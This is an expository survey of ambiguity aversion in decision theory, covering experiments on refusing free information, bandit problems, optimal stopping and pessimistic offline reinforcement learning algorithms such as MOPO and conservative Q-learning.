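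In Li's model, whether an ambiguity-averse agent dislikes partial information depends on the form its ambiguity aversion takes. Agents with maxmin or Choquet preferences always dislike it, while agents with multiplier preferences are indifferent to it, as expected utility maximizers are. An agent with variational preferences, a wider family that includes both the maxmin and multiplier models, may like it. None of these agents refuses complete information. When the agent can act on what it learns, more ambiguity aversion doesn't always make partial information less valuable.

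Siniscalchi's and Li's theories make different predictions for an agent that can't change its bet. Siniscalchi's consistent planner would not mind receiving information, because its later self could not depart from the plan, but Li's agent would still pay to avoid it. An experiment that offered people information after they had locked in a bet could distinguish the two theories.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Li cites a 1996 study by Lerman and colleagues, in which 40% of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer declined the results of a genetic test. A positive result would leave a person unsure how likely they were to fall ill, so ambiguity aversion might play a part. But people who decline such tests also mention insurance, doubts about the test's accuracy and fear of their own emotional reaction.

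### Messages that may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested dilation with messages that might be false. Participants bet 20 dollars on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. A computer then reported the ball's colour, but a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the report was true. If the message could be right anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, the chance of either colour also ranges from 20% to 80% after either message. An ambiguity-averse agent that updates prior by prior should value the bet less after any message, and should pay not to receive one. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same prediction, because both messages are equally likely under every prior.

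Most people didn't behave this way. Shishkin and Ortoleva analysed 89 Princeton students, 35 of whom were ambiguity-averse. In the averse group, 57% put exactly the same value on the bet before and after the message, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. Participants who were more strongly averse were no more likely to change their valuation. When asked what they would pay to receive or avoid the message, about half of the averse group gave a price of roughly zero, and 37% would pay to avoid it. Slightly more of the ambiguity-neutral participants, 43%, would pay to avoid it, so dilation is a poor explanation for these refusals.

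The 17 participants who liked ambiguity did react, and 59% of them valued the bet more after a message, as the theory predicts. People evidently understood that the message made the odds unclear. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that ambiguity-averse people may ignore messages that would only hurt them. Or they may make the best plan in advance and keep to it.

Most of Kops and Pasichnichenko's participants paid to avoid learning a ball's colour, while most of Shishkin and Ortoleva's ignored a message of doubtful reliability. One reason for the difference may be how the experimenters asked. Participants in the first experiment compared an informed bet directly with an uninformed one, while those in the second priced the bets separately, which often reduces ambiguity aversion. The type of information may matter too, because a message from a source that lies an unknown share of the time is easier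 to dismiss than the actual colour of a ball. Kops and Pasichnichenko's 2023 paper also reports that information of ambiguous reliability does not reproduce their result.

### Is it irrational to refuse?

In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as paying to avoid information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. In their view, people in Ellsberg experiments misapply a rule of thumb that works well in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. Siniscalchi replied that an ambiguity-averse agent's preferences do change as news arrives, and that it is sensible for the agent to foresee this and plan around it.

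Li credits Siniscalchi with the point that any theory of dynamic choice under ambiguity must give up one of four attractive assumptions. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out its earlier plans. The second is consequentialism, which means that once news has ruled out some cases, the agent ignores what it would have received in them. The third is reduction, which means that the agent doesn't care in what steps it learns the outcome. The fourth is that the agent may find any event ambiguous.

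Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and Li gives up reduction, and the agents in both theories sometimes refuse free information. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. Their agent makes the best plan in advance and sticks to it, so free information can't hurt it. The committed agents in Li and Zhou's version of Blackwell's theorem are much the same. But the choices of Hanany and Klibanoff's agent depend on payoffs in cases that can no longer happen. In the marble example, an agent that has learned the coin picked urn X would bet on black because of what it would have won from urn Y. This makes some sense, because the bet was safe only because of the contents of urn Y.

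Epstein and Schneider (2003) took the remaining approach, which was to limit the sets of priors an agent can have. The set must combine every possible view of how likely each piece of news is with every possible view of the odds after that news. Such an agent has no reason to avoid news, because it is already as pessimistic as the news could make it. But in Kops and Pasichnichenko's urn, it would have to think that "3 or 4" could win with any chance from 0 to 11/16. It would be ignoring the only thing it knows for certain about that bet, that 11 of the 21 balls are marked 3 or 4.

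Philosophers and statisticians have also argued about whether a rational person can have a set of probabilities. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such a person may pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele call this a trilemma: paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, holding a set of probabilities seems rational, and every plausible rule for acting on such a set seems to permit paying. They question whether all the rules are equally bad, and recommend one that rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set.

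In the marble example, an agent following this rule may bet or decline after learning which urn the coin picked, because each choice is better under some of the agent's probabilities. Since the agent might still bet, learning isn't clearly worse than paying to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule sometimes permits an agent to pay for ignorance but never requires this, and they cite earlier results showing that no rule for sets of probabilities can do better.

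However, if a bet on Ellsberg's urn A wins with a chance of 0.5 and a bet on urn B wins with a chance between 0.38 and 0.62, the rule permits either bet. It avoids forcing the agent to refuse information by dropping the strict preference for known odds that defines ambiguity aversion. An agent that strictly prefers urn A still needs another way to handle new information.

Experiments can at least show whether people stand by ambiguity-averse choices once they understand them. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023), subjects' choices reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein would expect. But when the experimenters explained the problem more fully, subjects moved towards the choices that ambiguity aversion models predict, whether or not expected utility also allowed those choices. This suggests that people find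 ambiguity-averse choices reasonable, but it doesn't show that they would find it reasonable to pay to avoid information.

### When information ends ambiguity and when it creates it

Free information can't hurt a maxmin agent if every possible piece of news leaves a single probability for each event the agent might bet on. The news then creates no new worst case, so Good's argument holds under each of the agent's priors. Learning the exact composition of an urn meets this condition. The agent may worry about which composition it will hear, but once it hears, it knows the odds and can choose the best bet.

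Information can harm an agent when the agent knows the odds of a bet only because unknown quantities cancel out, and the information separates those quantities. This happens when the agent learns which urn the coin picked in the marble example, or the colour of the ball in Kops and Pasichnichenko's experiment. Learning the colour is harmless to an agent that already knows the composition. Suppose 4 of the 11 balls of unknown colour are green and 7 are blue. An agent that knows this bets on 1 if it hears "green" and on 4 if it hears "blue", and so wins with 12 of the 21 balls. Whatever the division, an agent that knows it can win with at least 11 balls, which is as good as the uninformed bet.

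Much real news is useful even though it leaves some ambiguity. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) describes an urn of 10 balls that is equally likely to have 9 red balls or 9 black ones. The agent sees a draw from a second urn, which has the same contents plus an unknown number of red balls and the same number of black ones. If no balls were added, a red draw raises the chance of red in the first urn from 0.5 to 0.82. If 45 of each colour were added, it raises the chance only to 0.53. A black draw lowers the chance to 0.18 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

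An agent that doesn't know how many balls were added, and has to bet on red, may fear that a red signal is weak and a black one is strong. Its worst-case chance of winning then averages about 0.36, down from 0.5 before the signal. An agent free to choose its colour can bet on whichever colour it sees, which gives it at least a 0.53 chance of winning. The same signal therefore hurts one maxmin agent and helps the other, because only the second can change its bet. Epstein and Halevy found in an experiment that people departed further from Bayes' rule when they didn't know a signal's strength than when they did.

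Whether an agent wants free information also depends on how much ambiguity remains. In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) consider an agent that sees a ball drawn from one of two urns and has to guess which urn it came from. One urn has 6 green balls, 3 blue and 1 of unknown colour, and the other has 2 green, 5 blue and 3 unknown. If a correct guess pays 1, seeing the ball raises the value of the bet from 0.5 to about 0.6 for a moderately ambiguity-averse agent. But if someone adds 10 balls without telling the agent their colours or which urns they are in, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent may prefer to guess without seeing the drawn ball.

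## Learning by trying uncertain options

The agents described so far could learn about an option without choosing it, by drawing a sample ball or buying a forecast, but often that is impossible. A doctor who wants to know whether a new treatment beats the old one has to give it to someone, and a commuter who wants to know whether another route is faster has to drive it. In such cases, an ambiguity-averse agent can learn about an uncertain option only by choosing it, which it would rather avoid.

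Statisticians call repeated choice among uncertain options a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each option, or arm, has an unknown average payoff, and the agent learns about an arm only by playing it.

### A two-period example

Suppose an agent chooses twice between a safe option that pays 0.5 and an unknown option that pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The unknown option's chance of success is either 0.2 or 0.8, and it is the same for both choices. The probability w that it is 0.8 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, as with the urn whose contents the agent could pay to learn.

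Playing safe both times pays 1. An agent that tries the unknown option first should stay with it after a success and go back to the safe option after a failure. That plan is worth

$$V(w) = (0.2 + 0.6w) + (0.04 + 0.6w) + 0.5\,(0.8 - 0.6w) = 0.64 + 0.9w$$

The first term is the expected payoff in the first period. The other two are the second-period payoffs from staying after a success and from switching after a failure. Trying the unknown option beats playing safe if w is above 0.4.

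A Bayesian who gives the two cases equal weight values the plan at 1.09, so it experiments. The maxmin agent judges the plan by its worst case, where w is 0.3, and values it at 0.91, so it chooses the safe option and learns nothing. If the unknown option is good, the maxmin agent gets 0.54 less on average than it would have by experimenting. If the option is bad, it gets 0.36 more.

Suppose someone offers to reveal the truth before the first choice. Over the two periods, the agent gets 1.6 if the news is good and 1 from the safe option if it is bad. The Bayesian expects 1.3 with the information and 1.09 without it, so it will pay up to 0.21. The maxmin agent expects 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.18 with the information and 1 from playing safe without it, so it will pay only 0.18. It thinks the news will probably be bad, in which case it would choose the safe option, as it would have done without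 the information.

Having more periods makes trying the unknown option more attractive, because the agent has longer to use what it learns. With three periods, the maxmin agent values starting with the unknown option at 1.46, still less than the 1.5 from the safe option. With four, it values starting with the unknown option at 2.01, slightly more than the 2 from the safe option. But a maxmin agent that can't rule out w = 0 would never try the unknown option, however many periods it had.

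### The Gittins index

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a simple way to solve many bandit problems. The agent gives each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and always plays the arm with the highest one. The index is the sure payment per period that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment from now on and trying the arm with the option to switch to the payment later. It is higher than the arm's expected payoff when the agent might learn something useful, because the agent can stop playing the arm if it turns out to be bad.

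Gittins's result assumes that play goes on forever, that the agent discounts future payoffs at a constant rate and that arms don't change while nobody is playing them, but the same definition of the index also works for two periods. In the example, the unknown option has an index of 0.56 for the Bayesian and 0.43 for the maxmin agent, while their expected payoffs from playing it once are 0.5 and 0.38. Both agents therefore add a similar amount for what they might learn, about 0.06 and 0.05. The maxmin agent's index is lower mainly because it starts with a more pessimistic estimate of the option's payoff.

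### Being told and finding out

*Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001) reports three experiments on why people try unfamiliar options too rarely. In the first, subjects experimented less than they should have, even though experimenting had no cost of its own and all the options were equally risky once their averages were known. In the second, subjects reported their Gittins indexes, and Anderson tested whether a bias towards immediate payoffs explained the lack of experimentation. It didn't seem to be the main reason, because the bias changed over time, which the theory doesn't allow.

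The third experiment tested ambiguity aversion. Subjects had lower than optimal indexes but offered more than the optimal price to learn the options' true averages. A later article, Anderson (2012), reports that both differences were statistically significant across six two-armed bandits. People seemed to undervalue information they had to find out for themselves and overvalue information that someone would give them.

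Anderson had predicted both results from ambiguity aversion, but the maxmin agent in the two-period example offers too little for the truth because it is as pessimistic about the news as it is about the option. Anderson defines ambiguity aversion differently, as a dislike of variance in the distribution from which an option's average is drawn. An agent like this has a single distribution in mind, so it expects good news as often as the Bayesian does, and it knows that the news will remove the variance it dislikes. If the maxmin agent valued the unknown option at 0.91 but expected good news half the time, it would pay 0.30 for the truth, well above the Bayesian's 0.21.

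The experimental setting fits Anderson's definition. In the two ambiguity aversion tasks shown on the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, each option's average comes from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown proportion. This leaves less room for pessimism about what people will learn than a real unknown would.

The thesis also has a result that ambiguity aversion doesn't explain. Subjects' errors changed with the number of periods, but not with small changes in the mean and variance of the distribution. If people disliked variance, the errors should have changed with these too. Anderson concludes that ambiguity aversion is a likely cause of the errors, along with the shortcuts people take in a difficult calculation.

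*Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment* (Engle-Warnick and Laszlo, 2016) describes an experiment in which 72 participants played a 25-round game and had to decide when to switch from an old technology to a more efficient one. Switching immediately was the worst choice, but nobody told them how earnings depended on the timing. Before playing for money, they could buy unpaid practice games at 50 Canadian cents each. A month earlier, the researchers had measured how often each participant would pay to swap a lottery with unknown odds for one with even odds.

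The more ambiguity-averse participants bought more practice, while the more risk-averse ones bought less. The correlation with ambiguity aversion was only about 0.2, but its direction supports Anderson's distinction. People who dislike unknown odds will pay to learn more about them when they can do so without betting on the unknown option. The practice didn't make them better at the game, and the few who practised four times earned less than those who never practised.

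### How confident the agent has to be

Pourbabaee (2020), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, studies how ambiguity aversion affects experimentation when play goes on forever. The agent chooses between an arm with a known return and an arm whose average return is either high or low but hidden by random noise. The agent has a single prior about whether that average is high or low, but it doesn't trust its model of the noise, and it has Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences.

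The agent plays the ambiguous arm as long as its probability that the arm is good stays above some threshold, and then switches to the safe arm. This threshold is higher for more ambiguity-averse agents. Pourbabaee gives an example in which the safe arm returns 1, the ambiguous arm returns 0 or 2, and the noise may shift results up or down by 0.5 on average. In the last period, an agent that assumes the noise averages zero needs to be 50% sure that the arm is good to play it, while an agent that plans for the worst needs to be 75% sure.

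The worst case is harder to identify in earlier periods, when the noise affects both what the agent earns and what it learns. Noise that pushes results down makes the agent poorer now but makes a good result more convincing. Noise that pushes results up has the opposite effects. The agent has to guard against whichever would hurt it more.

Pourbabaee then adds an expert who provides unambiguous information about the uncertain arm. This always raises the threshold, probably because the agent has less need to experiment when it can learn from the expert. The expert is most valuable to an agent that would otherwise play the ambiguous arm without much evidence in its favour.

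In *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity* (Meyer and Shi, 1995), subjects chose repeatedly between two imaginary airlines, one with a known chance of departing on time and one whose chance they could learn only by flying with it. They tried the unknown airline too little when it was promising and too much when it wasn't. Ambiguity aversion could explain the first mistake but not the second. Perhaps subjects hoped for the best when the odds looked poor, as people often do with unknown odds in Ellsberg experiments.

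### Neglected chances to learn

Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, found that many people don't seem to notice that they could learn from trying an unknown option. An ambiguity-averse person might instead understand what they could learn and still decide it wasn't worth it.

In their first experiment, students bet on the colour of a poker chip for 10 euros. One bag held five red and five black chips, and the other held ten chips in unknown proportion. Of the 31 students who made a single bet, 7 chose the unknown bag. Another 33 students had to pick one bag and bet on it twice, with the chip put back between draws. The unknown bag was the better choice for them, because a player who sees red on the first draw can bet on red for the second and win 54.5% of the time. The two bets are worth 10.45 euros on average, against 10 for the known bag. Yet only 13 of the 33 chose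 the unknown bag.

A third group faced the same choice with four chips in each bag, so that one draw revealed more. The unknown bag was now worth 11.20 euros, but only 10 of 35 students chose it. If people had been weighing the benefit of learning against a dislike of unknown odds, more of them should have chosen the unknown bag when that benefit was larger. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but there was no sign of one. Of the 23 students who chose an unknown bag for two bets, nine then bet against the evidence of the first draw.

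Trautmann and Zeckhauser next had 47 students draw a chip from each bag before choosing one bag for a single bet. Only 36% picked the unknown bag, even though they could now bet on the colour they had seen. Some said that drawing one red chip guaranteed only one red chip in the unknown bag, whereas the known bag guaranteed five. This is an extreme version of maxmin reasoning, in which the agent considers every composition that the draw hasn't ruled out.

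The students did value information when asked to put a price on it. In another experiment, 43 students bet on a bag of four marbles and stated how much of a 20-euro prize they would give up to see a sample marble first. With the sample, a prize of 16.20 euros was worth as much as 20 euros without it. About half of the students gave an answer within roughly two euros of this, but a third would accept a much smaller prize, 9.07 euros on average. That would be too little even if the sample revealed the right colour for certain, since a 20-euro prize at even odds is worth 10 euros. More than half of these students then bet on the wrong colour after seeing the sample. Trautmann and Zeckhauser warn that some people may have misunderstood the pricing method, but together the results resemble Anderson's, in that people showed too little interest in trying uncertain options and were willing to pay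 too much for information about them.

People did better when a single draw would reveal what was in the unknown bag. When that bag held either two red marbles or two black ones, 24 of 32 students chose it for their two bets. But most didn't apply the lesson to the four-chip bags that came next, where only 10 of the same students chose the unknown one.

The unknown bags in these experiments were less ambiguous than Ellsberg's. Blindfolded students filled the ten-chip bag from a box with equal numbers of red and black chips, so a statistician could have calculated the odds of every composition. The experiments therefore show that people neglect learning when the odds are hard to work out, and ambiguity aversion is only one possible reason.

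### Avoiding the unknown while looking for change

In some bandit experiments people prefer the options they know least about, and in others they avoid them. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, argue that people have both tendencies and that the dominant one depends on the task.

Sixty-two participants played a bandit task with six arms, three blue and three red. On each play they could win money, lose money or do neither, and the stakes were one Swiss franc for blue arms and two for red. On each trial, all the arms of one colour could switch between good and bad without warning, with probability 1/16 for blue and 1/4 for red. A participant could be unsure about an arm either because they had seen few results from it or because it had probably changed.

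The researchers compared several formulas for predicting people's choices. One subtracted a penalty from an arm's estimated value in proportion to how little the player knew about its odds. Another added a bonus for arms that had probably changed since the player last tried them. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call this novelty seeking. The bonus alone predicted choices better than the penalty alone for 95% of participants, and combining the two improved predictions further for 82%. People apparently sought change but were wary of arms whose odds they knew poorly.

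This mixture also earned the most in 500 computer simulations of the task. Avoiding poorly known arms did better than either seeking them out or ignoring how well known each arm was. This is surprising because the standard advice is to explore the least-known options. But what a player learned in this task soon went out of date, so the result doesn't show that avoiding unknown options helps in stable environments, where the agent can use what it learns for longer. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts also suggest that people explored more freely in earlier experiments because they had less to lose.

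### When to stop looking

In a bandit problem, the agent earns rewards while it learns, whereas in an optimal stopping problem it spends resources gathering evidence before making one final choice. For example, a researcher might run a trial before deciding whether to approve a drug. The statistician Abraham Wald studied optimal stopping problems in the 1940s. Ambiguity can make the agent gather evidence for longer or refuse to gather any.

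Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, add such a choice to Ellsberg's two urns. The known urn is half red. The other has a proportion of red of either ½ + α or ½ − α, and the weight on the first case lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, so a larger ε means more ambiguity. A correct bet pays 1. Before betting, a maxmin agent can watch a noisy signal that drifts up if the urn is mostly red and down if it is mostly the other colour, at a cost of c per unit of time. If σ is the size of the noise, the agent refuses to look at the signal whenever

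$$\ell\Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\Big) \ge \frac{2\alpha^3}{c\,\sigma^2}, \qquad \ell(r) = 2\log\frac{r}{1-r} - \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The left side grows with ambiguity. The right side is larger when the urn is more lopsided, the signal is clearer or watching is cheaper. For a Bayesian with equal weights, ε is zero, so the left side is zero and the Bayesian always watches for at least a moment.

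For the urn that is 20% or 80% red, with a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 on each possibility, α is 0.3 and ε is 0.4. Let σ be 1. If watching costs 0.01 per unit of time, Epstein and Ji's formulas imply that the Bayesian watches for 8.1 units on average and then picks the right colour 88% of the time. The maxmin agent watches for 10.7 units and is right 91% of the time. If watching costs more than 0.015, the maxmin agent doesn't watch at all and bets on the known urn, whereas the Bayesian still watches for about 3.6 units at a cost of 0.02.

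Both effects come from the agent's pessimism about the evidence. When the signal favours red, the agent gives as much weight as it can to the possibility that the urn is mostly the other colour, so it expects the signal to reverse and learning to be slow. It also needs stronger evidence than the Bayesian to choose the ambiguous urn over the known one. Observing the signal briefly would be useless to the agent, so it plans to observe for a long time or not at all.

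In this model, an agent that starts watching the unknown urn never goes back to the known one. The agent is certain that the unknown urn is lopsided, so it treats a signal near zero as noise and is back where it started. Epstein and Ji expect this to change if the agent thinks the unknown urn might be evenly balanced, because a weak signal would then be evidence of balance.

Whether a safe option is available also affects the decision to stop collecting data. Epstein and Ji consider a maxmin statistician who has to accept one of two hypotheses and can't fall back on a known bet. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, this statistician may stop even when a Bayesian with any one of the statistician's priors would continue. This is because the maxmin statistician, unlike each of those Bayesians, isn't confident about how informative the next results will be. Asking a panel of experts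 with different opinions whether to collect more data could therefore give a different answer from asking one ambiguity-averse expert.

### Searching too long, and stopping to prevent it

Epstein and Ji's agent never departs from its plan, because its set of priors is large enough to include the worst cases it will consider later. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, drop that assumption. Their agent updates each prior separately and reconsiders the worst case as evidence arrives, like the agents who refuse free information.

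As Auster and colleagues set out, a Bayesian in this problem keeps experimenting while its belief lies between two thresholds and acts once the belief leaves that range. An ambiguity-averse agent tends to experiment for too long when it is moderately uncertain. When it is very uncertain, it may stop too early, because it would like to experiment for a while and then act but foresees that its later self would keep experimenting. A change in belief that makes a Bayesian stop can make this agent resume, and it sometimes decides at random whether to stop.

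In both theories, some ambiguity can prolong learning and a lot can cut it short, though Epstein and Ji's agent refuses to learn because the evidence looks too weak to be worth gathering. This makes it hard to infer someone's attitude to ambiguity from how long they search.

In *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, Georgalos and Hey (2019) tested Epstein and Ji's predictions on 114 people at the University of York. In each of 20 rounds, participants chose between a bag with equal numbers of red and blue tokens and a bag with more of one color, without knowing which color. Before choosing, they could watch a moving signal for 2 or 4 pence a second. They paid to watch in 64% of rounds. In the rest, they chose the known bag 74% of the time, as the theory suggests.

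Other results fit the theory less well. After watching the signal, people still went back to the known bag 14% of the time, which the theory rules out. They did this more often when the unknown bag was only slightly lopsided. With the less lopsided bag, people also waited for stronger evidence when the cost doubled, although the theory predicts that they would settle for weaker evidence. When Georgalos and Hey fitted both models to the data, they classified 47% of the participants who had used the signal as Bayesians and the rest as followers of Epstein and Ji's model.

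### How ignorance can become permanent

Experience reduces ambiguity only about the options an agent tries. If the unknown option in the two-period example succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that always chooses the safe option earns 0.5 per period instead of 0.8 and never sees evidence that it chose wrong.

Game theorists call a stable situation of this sort a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else. Ordinary Bayesians can get stuck this way too, for instance by giving up on a good option after it fails on the first few tries.

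Pierpaolo Battigalli and three co-authors showed in 2015 that greater ambiguity aversion creates more of these equilibria. An agent that keeps doing the same thing in a stable environment learns the odds of its usual choice, but not those of the alternatives. If the agent is ambiguity-averse, this familiarity makes the usual choice more attractive. Suppose that choice has a known 45% chance of paying 1, and an untried alternative could have any chance from 40% to 70%. A Bayesian who expects the middle of that range would switch even if it cared only about the next payoff. A maxmin agent that cared only about the next payoff would stay, and it would learn nothing about the alternative from another thousand rounds of the usual choice.

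Trautmann and Zeckhauser describe similar behaviour outside the laboratory. They cite a study by Muthukrishnan and colleagues in which consumers preferred established brands to cheaper, less familiar ones that they considered just as good. The preference was strongest among people who also avoided urns with unknown contents. Even a doctor or financial adviser with no dislike of ambiguity may stick with the usual choice to avoid blame, since an unusual one that turns out badly could lead to criticism or a lawsuit.

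A patient agent can escape the trap, as in the four-period version of the example, where one trial might benefit the agent in several later periods. A free trial or another person's experience can also help, because the agent learns about the alternative without having to bet on it.

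## Pessimism in reinforcement learning and the preference for familiar states

Some engineers design reinforcement learning systems to act as if they were ambiguity-averse. In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called an agent learns which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. A bandit problem is the simplest case, with only one state.

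Agents usually learn by trial and error, but that can be too dangerous for a program that recommends medical treatments or drives a car. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. An agent that overrates an option in a bandit problem discovers its mistake by choosing that option, but an offline agent can't try options during training, and it tends to overrate the ones it knows least about.

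### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a bandit to illustrate the problem. If each option's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n samples typically misses the option's true average by about 1/√n. If ten such options all have a true average of 0 and the dataset has four samples of each, the highest sample average will typically be about 0.77. An agent that picks that option will expect a reward of about 0.77 but receive 0 on average.

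Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the lucky samples that inflate an option's estimate also make the agent choose it. Options with few samples have the least reliable averages, so they produce the largest overestimates. The problem gets worse when the agent has to plan many steps ahead. A dataset rarely covers every action in every state, and the agent calculates the value of early actions from its estimates for later ones, so errors in the later estimates carry over to the earlier ones.

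The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of an action or state by more when there is less data about it. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Option A has 100 samples with an average of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Option B has four samples with an average of 0.8, so it scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A pessimistic agent chooses A, even though B has the higher average. It would need at least 12 samples of B with the same average to prefer B.

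Adding the same term instead of subtracting it gives 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, so an optimist takes B. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism is the standard strategy for agents that can collect new data, because it sends them to the places they know least about. If B turns out to be bad, such an agent soon finds out, whereas an offline optimist would never get the data to correct its mistake.

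Taking A isn't necessarily a sign of ambiguity aversion. A Bayesian who starts with no opinion about the options takes B, which has about a 65% chance of being better. But a Bayesian who expects most options to be worth 0, give or take 0.5, puts little trust in four samples. This Bayesian values B at 0.40 and A at 0.58, and so takes A, as the pessimist does, without any dislike of unknown odds.

### The worst plausible model

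In the bandit, the pessimist is exactly a maxmin agent. If the agent thinks the true average could be anywhere within 1/√n of the sample average, the lowest possible value is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

With more than one state, the agent needs a model of how its actions change the state and what rewards they bring. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe the conservative approach as choosing the policy π that solves

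$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in M} J(\pi, m)$$

Here M is the set of models that fit the data, and J(π, m) is the expected total reward from policy π if model m is correct. The models' predictions agree for well-recorded situations and differ for the rest, so policies that go where data is scarce have low worst-case expected rewards. The Bayesian alternative replaces the minimum with an average over the models, which the paper calls ambiguity-neutral.

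Subtracting a penalty at each step is a less strict version of this calculation and takes less computation, but it can miss hedges. Suppose the data shows that the average rewards of two unfamiliar actions add up to 1, but not how much each contributes. A maxmin agent can then avoid the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose between them, as with the two colours in urn B, but an agent that penalizes each action separately would still penalize the coin toss.

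### When pessimism is efficient

Jin and colleagues proved a limit on how much a pessimistic agent can lose. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it estimates the value of every action a in every state s, subtracts a penalty Γ, and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose the penalties are large enough that every estimate is within Γ of the truth. The agent's expected total reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most

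$$2\sum_{h} E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy π* would encounter.

The proof for a bandit has three steps. First, the chosen option is worth at least its penalized score. Second, that score is at least as high as the best option's penalized score, because the agent chooses the option with the highest one. Third, the best option's penalized score is at most 2Γ below its true value. In the example, the agent loses at most 0.2 if A is the best option and at most 1.0 if B is. These limits hold only if both estimates are within 1/√n of the truth, which is true of each only about 68% of the time, so a more reliable guarantee needs a larger penalty.

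A pessimistic agent's possible loss depends on how well the data covers the best policy, and gaps elsewhere don't matter. Earlier guarantees required data on everything any policy might do. More generally, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the data covers well.

Jin and colleagues also proved that, for a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes, their algorithm is minimax optimal up to factors that depend on the size and length of the problem. This means no algorithm can have a worst-case guarantee that is better by more than these factors. But minimax optimality is a worst-case standard, so it suits an agent that reasons about the worst case. The theorem doesn't show that pessimism yields the most reward on average over the environments an agent is likely to meet.

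### MOPO, MOReL and conservative Q-learning

Three algorithms from 2020 made pessimism practical for neural networks. *MOPO* (2020) first trains several networks to predict what each action leads to. The agent then practises in the simulation that these networks provide, with each simulated reward r reduced to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where u is the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Algorithms of this type usually measure u by how much the networks disagree, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MOPO's main theorem is that the resulting policy can be as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable.

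MOReL also trains a model, then uses it to build a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages the agent from leaving known regions. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of an action in a given state, called a Q-value, without using a simulation. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that the algorithm adds a term to the training objective that keeps these estimates low.

Later methods have improved on these early results. Ni, Derman and colleagues compare methods on D4RL, a standard benchmark that includes 12 datasets of simulated robots running and hopping. A score of 0 represents random behaviour and 100 represents an expert. Conservative Q-learning averages 61.6 and MOPO 70.3, while the best conservative method in the comparison averages 83.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes the use of a MOPO-style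 penalty on real robots.

### Is the pessimism necessary?

Ni, Derman and colleagues argue that it often isn't. They trained agents on data from only one arm of a two-armed bandit, an arm that paid off half the time, and then let them play 100 rounds with both arms available. With a large enough penalty, an agent stayed with the familiar arm however good the other one was. A Bayesian agent tried the unfamiliar arm briefly and then settled on the better one. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unfamiliar arm was bad and much better when that arm was good.

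They then built a Bayesian agent for harder tasks and tested it on 33 datasets. It beat the previous best results on seven, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant. On the 12 running and hopping datasets it averaged 80.1, close to the best conservative method's 83.6. But on a set of maze tasks it scored 28.8, while the best other method that learned a model scored 64.9. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low-quality behaviour or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with a narrow range of decent behaviour.

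Adding a small penalty to the Bayesian agent made little difference to its average score on the running and hopping tasks, while a strong penalty lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one hopping task, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Even without a penalty, the agent was cautious in one respect, because it ended each simulated run when the model became too uncertain. Ending runs at a lower level of uncertainty made performance collapse, because the agent then relied more on inflated estimates of what would come next.

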